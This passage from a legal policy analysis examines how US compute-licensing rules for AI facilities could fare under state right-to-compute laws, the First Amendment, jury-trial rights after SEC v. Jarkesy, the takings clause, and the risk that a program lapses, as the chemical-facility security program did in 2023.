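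A state that issues its own licenses may face stricter limits under its own constitution. New York's highest court, for example, rejected *New York v. Burger*'s exception to the warrant requirement under the state constitution in 1992, so *Burger* no longer settles whether warrantless inspections are allowed there.

### Right-to-compute laws

Montana has gone further than any other state in protecting computing from regulation. Under the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025), state and local restrictions on owning or using computing resources for lawful purposes must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest" if they infringe rights to property and free expression. This closely resembles strict scrutiny, the hardest test American courts apply to a law. The act expressly covers permits and conditions, so it would apply to a state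 compute license.

A narrow license could still survive a legal challenge. Preventing the theft of a dangerous model is arguably a compelling interest, although the act's list of examples doesn't include it. The state would also have to show that no less restrictive rule would work. That would be hard to show for ControlAI's threshold of about 100 chips, which covers many harmless clusters, and easier for a threshold of 100,000.

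As introduced in January 2025, the bill required companies using AI to run critical infrastructure to be able to shut the system down and return control to people, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Right to Compute Act SB 212 was introduced to the Montana Senate*. The final act requires only a risk management policy, which the company can write after it starts using the system. The original shutdown requirement applied to AI that controls facilities such as power plants, not to the data centers where models run.

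The *Right to Compute Act*, a model bill from the conservative American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), uses the same legal standard but omits even the duty to write a risk policy. By May 2026, legislators had introduced similar bills in New Hampshire, Ohio, South Carolina and Virginia (Route Fifty, *More states look to preempt local AI laws, report finds*, 2026). The New Hampshire bill passed the House by voice vote (Business NH Magazine, *‘Right to Compute’ Bill Passes House While Proposed Data Center Precautions Flop*) but went to further study and did not become law (Citizens Count, *HB 1124 (2026)*, 2026). The Ohio bill, which would require risk policies for AI-run infrastructure, cleared a House committee in June (FastDemocracy, *Enact the Ohio Right to Compute Act*).

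Barkley and Chinault, in *Right to Compute Explained*, argue that governments should punish harmful conduct rather than restrict computing power. They object to licenses based on computing thresholds because a threshold meant for the largest developers can later be lowered to cover universities and startups. That is a fair warning about drafting. But punishing conduct works less well when the harm is irreversible, as a fine can't undo the theft of model weights. Leslie Zellers of the Local Solutions Support Center, which opposes right-to-compute bills, told Route Fifty that no right is absolute and that governments have legitimate reasons to regulate access to AI.

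None of these laws could stop a federal license, because under the Constitution a valid federal law overrides a conflicting state one. Montana's law applies only to state and local bodies and expressly leaves federal law unaffected. Montana's legislature could also repeal the act, although the right might survive repeal if courts accepted the act's claim that the state constitution already contains it.

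### Permits as a restraint on speech

Will Duffield of the Cato Institute called the Center for AI Policy's 2024 model act an "abjectly unconstitutional system of prior restraint." A prior restraint is a rule that forbids speech in advance, typically until an official approves it, and courts presume such rules are invalid. Mowshowitz quotes the statement, but his reply doesn't address the legal argument. He says critics from groups like Cato object to every bill this way, though he grants that they often identify real problems.

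The argument is strongest for the act's permits to possess or deploy a model. Some courts have treated computer code as speech. In 1999 a federal appeals panel held that export licensing of encryption code was a prior restraint, although the full court later withdrew that opinion to rehear the case. A developer could argue that publishing model weights is similar, and that a model's answers are speech too.

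A license for a building is much easier to defend. In *Lakewood v. Plain Dealer* (1988), the Supreme Court struck down a mayor's broad discretion over where newspapers could place their vending racks, but observed that ordinary building permits rarely work as censorship. Two years earlier, the Court had let New York officials seek to close a bookstore because of prostitution on the premises. Rules on locks, chip inventories and shutdown tests likewise apply regardless of a model's output.

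A license attached to a building could still face a First Amendment objection. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax on ink and paper because it singled out the press, and an AI company could compare chips to ink. Customer checks that ask about the purpose of a job might also let officials favor some ideas over others, and a score for "reputation" would be especially vulnerable to this objection. The license should therefore regulate the size and security risk of a job, and never the opinions a model will express.

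### Fines and juries

The Securities and Exchange Commission fined hedge fund manager George Jarkesy and his firm $300,000 for fraud after a hearing before one of the agency's own judges. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that they had a right to a jury because fraud was the kind of claim courts had traditionally heard and the fine was meant to punish.

The ruling left in place a 1977 decision that let the government impose workplace safety fines without a jury, because Congress had created duties that did not exist in traditional law. A fine for missing a monthly shutdown test seems similar to those safety fines, but a fine for lying to the agency about the test seems closer to a penalty for fraud.

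Appeals courts disagreed in 2025 about how broadly *Jarkesy* applies. One threw out a $57 million fine that the Federal Communications Commission had imposed on AT&T over customers' location data. Another upheld a fine of about $47 million against Verizon in a similar case, partly because Verizon could have refused to pay and waited for a jury trial when the government sued to collect.

A compute law could avoid most of this dispute by letting the agency propose a fine and the operator demand a jury trial before paying. This matters for penalties as large as the Kill Switch Act's $20 million a day. Trials are slow, so the agency would rely more on growth caps and suspensions. These measures are less likely to require a jury, because *Jarkesy* concerned money penalties, but the operator would still be entitled to a fair hearing.

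### Compensation for a forced halt

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay when it takes private property for public use. A temporary halt to computing at a facility probably wouldn't count as a taking in most cases. In 1942 the government ordered nonessential gold mines to close so that workers and equipment could move to more urgent wartime work. The Supreme Court ruled in 1958 that the government owed the owners nothing, because it had never taken possession of the mines or used them.

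A long halt is riskier for the government. Courts generally weigh the owner's losses, its reasonable expectations when it invested, and the character of the government's action. An operator that accepted a license with a clear halt clause would have less reason to expect uninterrupted operation than one that built its site before the law existed.

Taking over a site raises a different constitutional issue from shutting it down. During the Second World War, the government seized and ran a coal mine to prevent a strike, and the Supreme Court later held that the owner was entitled to compensation. Appointing a temporary manager after revoking a license could raise the same issue. The arrangement would be legally safer if the operator had agreed to it in the license and kept the profits.

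The government should not usually have to compensate a facility's owner for inspectors' access. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Supreme Court held that California had taken property by giving union organizers access to farms, but it said that reasonable health and safety inspections required as a condition of a license are generally not takings. Its examples included inspections of nuclear material.

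### When a security law expires

An inspection program can end because Congress fails to renew it, even if it survives every lawsuit. The Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards, which Congress let lapse, covered more than 3,000 American sites with dangerous chemicals. Homeland Security's cybersecurity agency, CISA, reviewed the sites' security plans, inspected them, and checked people with access against the government's terrorist watchlist.

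The program's legal authority expired on July 28, 2023. The House had voted 409–1 to extend it, but Senator Rand Paul blocked quick passage. CISA could no longer inspect sites, make them follow their security plans, or make them report new holdings of dangerous chemicals. It also stopped checking the roughly 9,000 names it had been receiving each month. Companies could keep their guards and fences voluntarily, but the government could no longer verify that they had.

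The same lapse would do more damage at compute facilities because they change quickly. A fast-growing site could triple its capacity during a one-year lapse, and the agency might never have checked an inventory that included most of its chips. New employees could gain access to model weights without government vetting, and an operator could open a new site without telling anyone.

Congress could prevent this by giving the licensing law no expiration date. If it wants a regular review, it could require a vote every five years but keep the existing conditions in force until it passes a replacement. The law should also fund inspections and vetting from license fees that the agency can spend without a new appropriation, because an agency that can't pay its inspectors can make little use of its legal right to enter a site.
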